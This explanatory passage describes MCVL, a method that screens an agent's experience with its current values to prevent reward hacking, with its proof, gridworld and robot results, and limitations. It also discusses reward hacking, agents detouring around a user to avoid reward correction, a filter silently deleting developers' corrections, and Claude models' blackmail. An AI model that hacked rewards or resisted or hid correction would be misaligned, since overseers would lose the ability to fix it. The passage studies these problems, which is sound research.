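1. The agent acts as usual and compares the reward with its reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience without a further check.
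2. If they differ, it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the buffer alone, while the other also gets the new experience in every batch.
3. It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value estimate, which stay frozen during the check.
4. It stores the experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other copy. Otherwise, it deletes the experience and starts a new episode.
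5. It takes an ordinary training step on the buffer, which also updates the reward model and the value estimate.

The score of a simulated run is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

where each r is a predicted reward, n is the number of simulated steps, and Q is the value estimate for what comes after them. Because of the last step in the procedure, the agent's values can still change, but nearly all the surprising experience that changes them has first passed a test by the values the agent had at the time. The filters for self-generated data described earlier judge an example by its quality, whereas MCVL judges an experience by what training on it would do to the agent.

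The copies have to train for a long time, usually 5,000 updates each in the simpler tasks. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes what the agent does, and by the time many updates have changed its behaviour, the reward model and the value estimate have learned to score the new behaviour favourably too.

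### Moving a box for a spurious reward

In Box Moving, a small game the researchers designed, the agent should push a box upwards by stepping on arrows. The early data come from a version without spurious rewards. In the full version, a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and an agent that maximises reward keeps pressing it while moving the box down.

In a simplified version, suppose moving the box up earns 1 point and moving it down loses 1, but each downward move now also presses the button, so a downward move earns −1 + 5 = 4 points in total. The reward model was not trained on the button and predicts −1. When the agent happens to move the box down, the difference between 4 and −1 triggers a check. The copy trained without the new experience keeps moving the box up, while the copy trained with it learns to move the box down. Over 30 moves, ignoring discounting and the final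 value estimate, the frozen reward model gives the first copy 30 points and the second −30, so the agent deletes the experience. An ordinary learner would have moved the box down from then on, because 4 points is more than 1.

A simpler rule is to delete every experience with a surprising reward, but an agent with this rule didn't learn the best policy. The full game also contains a second upward arrow, and an agent can legitimately score higher by alternating between the two arrows. In another version, the 5 points are at the top, where collecting them doesn't interfere with moving the box up. In that version, MCVL stored every experience and learned the best policy, because learning about the extra reward didn't lower the score.

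### Why the guarantee is twice the error

Let J be the total reward a policy would earn under the reward that the designers intended, and let Ĵ be the agent's score for it. Suppose the score is always within e of the truth. If the agent stores an experience, the copy that trained with it scored at least as high as the copy without it, so

J(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − e ≥ Ĵ(without) − e

Ĵ(without) − e ≥ J(without) − 2e

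Storing the experience therefore lowers the true total by at most 2e. For example, if e is 3, policies with true totals of 40 and 46 could both score 43, and the agent would then store an experience that lowers its true total from 46 to 40. By the same reasoning, the filter never rejects an experience that would raise the true total by more than 2e.

With γ = 0.95, 30 simulated steps and a perfect simulation, e is at most about 15.7 times the reward model's largest error plus 0.21 times the value estimate's largest error. If these errors are 0.05 and 1, e is at most about 1 and the bound is about 2, on a scale where the highest possible total is 20. But nobody knows e in practice, because the largest errors are likely to be in situations missing from the early data, such as the hack itself. The guarantee also covers only one decision, and small losses could add up over many. However, the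 same reward and value networks score both copies, so part of the error cancels out.

### Results in seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. Each task had an intended goal and a misleading reward.

| Task | Intended aim | Misleading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | 5 points for a button that the agent presses while moving the box down |
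| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden square | No punishment for crossing it when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Push diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch that makes a rock pay 10 points instead of costing 1 |
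| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | 50 points for holding the arm in one small region |
| Ant | Walk forwards on four legs | A sensor fault that rewards hitting the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A sensor fault that rewards running with the front very low |

They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared it with an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward. The ordinary learners exploited the misleading rewards, while MCVL ended up about as good as the Oracle in all seven tasks. A policy that stopped learning after the early data did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL's success there didn't come just from leaving its early policy unchanged.

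Another comparison makes the filter look less important. One agent kept learning without a filter, but took its rewards from the reward model as it stood after the early data. It matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, so freezing the reward model was enough in those five. The best evidence for the filter comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten unfiltered runs did worse than the Oracle's worst run. The unfiltered agent also did badly in Tomato Watering, but the filtered agent used a special world model there, so the comparison isn't fair.

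The researchers also considered a penalty for moving away from the policy learned on the early data. The penalty must be strong enough to make the hack unattractive but weak enough to allow honest improvement. In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight met both conditions in any of the ten runs. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable weight existed in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how the researchers measured the difference between policies and added randomness to them.

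Each full check in a typical gridworld takes 10,000 network updates and 1,200 simulated steps. On the robots, where only surprising rewards triggered checks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as without the filter. HalfCheetah, for example, took 272 minutes instead of 65. The main experiments used about 20 days of GPU time, 6 of them for the comparison agents. These tasks used small networks, and nobody has shown that the method is computationally practical for a large language model.

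### What the filter needs to work

MCVL depends on early experience without hacks. For the gridworlds, the researchers removed each hack from the game before collecting this data, so they had to know what the hack was. For the robots, random movements were enough because they hardly ever trigger the sensor faults. Without early training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving. After 300 steps of early training, it succeeded with every seed, although most agents hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

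The later world also has to look enough like the earlier one for the reward model's predictions to hold. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors instead of one made the filter less consistent, even though the change was purely visual. The filter also won't reject an exploit that the early rewards already favour. The researchers give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent collected boosts over and over instead of following the course. A reward model that had learned to value boosts would rate this behaviour highly.

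MCVL showed a different weakness in Tomato Watering. An agent that goes to the bucket sees watered tomatoes everywhere, so a world model that predicts only what the agent will see makes going there look excellent. MCVL avoided the hack only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in a virtual-reality headset who still knows where they are. The other main experiments used the environment's true rules for the simulations. MCVL also succeeded with a learned world model in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one.

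Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described the general problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what its sensors report. A reward-maximising agent would use the box to set its reward input to the maximum of 1. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because false observations teach it nothing about the world.

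Hibbard proposed basing utility on the state of the world that an agent infers with its world model, rather than on its observations. In one of his examples, an agent can observe a switch that may change only on every fourth step, and it earns a point each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. Its current values therefore give it a reason to avoid falsifying its observations, if its world model is accurate enough to predict the loss.

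### The same filter protects bad values

The proof of the guarantee doesn't require the intended reward to be good, so it also applies to an agent whose early values are bad. If the agent's scores are within e of the truth as judged by those values, then by the same two lines of proof, no stored experience will set it back by more than 2e as judged by the same values.

In the simplified box game, the same filter can also reject a correction. Suppose the early data came from a faulty version that gave 1 point for moving the box down and −1 for moving it up. The developers fix the fault and give 4 points for upward moves, to help the agent change its habits. The agent tries an upward move, expecting −1, and receives 4. The copy that learns from this starts moving the box up. The frozen reward model gives that copy −30 points, compared with 30 for the copy that keeps moving the box down, so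 the agent deletes the correction. The numbers are the same as for the hack, so the filter can't distinguish the two cases. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated early estimates "can entrench bad preferences".

The filter may even reject experience that would only correct a belief. Say the cup robot wanders into the cellar and finds ten cups. If its reward model has learned that each cup is worth a point, the copy that goes to the cellar scores 10 points an evening, and the robot stores the experience. But the model may have learned only that kitchen trips are worth 4 points, and predict 0 for the cellar. The copy that goes to the cellar then scores 0, compared with 4 for going to the kitchen, and the robot deletes the experience of its best evening so far. An ordinary learning trap ends once the agent gathers the missing evidence, but this one would continue because the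 robot discards that evidence.

Agents that plan ahead have the same problem before they gather any data. In a gridworld from Everitt and Hutter's paper, an agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, but is corrected if the agent walks past a user. An agent that foresees this correction and judges the future by its current reward function walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and Filan's team add that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning and exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

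Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that accept the correction. The first judges the future by its current reward function but plans as if it would always follow that function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The second treats the right reward function as an unknown fact and the user's correction as evidence about it, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. Its designers have to specify how users' behaviour reveals what users want. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent might also value the information enough to interrogate the user by force.

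MCVL itself gives the agent no way to resist its developers. They run the filter, so they can switch it off, put corrections straight into the buffer or retrain the reward model. The danger is that they may not notice that the agent has been deleting their corrections.

### Who should choose the experience

Developers can also choose the experience themselves. Each way of choosing assumes that somebody's values, or some reward, can be trusted.

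| What decides the experience | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| A filter based on the agent's current values | The agent's early values, more than the rewards that arrive later |
| Data that developers write or select | The developers' values, and their predictions of what the data will teach |
| Varied training situations | The task reward, in every situation the agent meets |
| A separate exploring policy | The task reward, and an intrinsic reward that leads to the data the task needs |
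| An agent that asks its user | The user's values, and the agent's reading of them |

Data selected by developers work even when the agent's current values are bad, because the agent doesn't choose what it learns from. The advice that made Claude models less willing to blackmail is an example. But developers can't always predict what data will teach, as the owl-loving students showed.

Varied situations help when an agent could confuse the intended goal with another one, as in CoinRun. Developers can vary the levels at random, or they can have a program look for the most useful ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a program that keeps adjusting the training situations to increase the agent's regret:

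regret = best possible score − agent's score

An agent that always runs to the end of the level has no regret when the coin is there, but high regret when the coin is somewhere else. The program therefore selects levels where the coin is not at the end, and the paper shows that this makes the agent less likely to learn to run to the end instead of to the coin.

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores can select levels where the agent can't improve. Suppose the agent scores 0 on a level where it could have scored 1, and −1 on a level where nobody could do better. The first level is more useful for training because it has higher regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. But choosing levels by regret can't correct a mistaken reward. If the reward favours pressing the button in Box Moving, an agent that moves the box up has high regret, and the program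 will look for levels that train it to press the button.

A separate exploring policy, like the one in Keller and colleagues' Dreamer agent, prevents the agent's current aims from narrowing the data it collects. But it doesn't protect against a mistaken task reward, and by exploring more widely it may find the mistake sooner. MCVL's filter could help here because it leaves exploration unchanged and controls only what the agent learns from the results.

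Whether to use the filter depends on which is more likely to be wrong, the agent's early values or its later rewards. The filter makes sense if developers have checked the early values carefully and expect later rewards to contain mistakes they can't foresee. If they are unsure about the early values, they need a way for corrections to bypass the filter. They could also keep the rejected experiences and read a sample, because a person who knows what the box is for can tell a hack from a correction even if both produce the same score.
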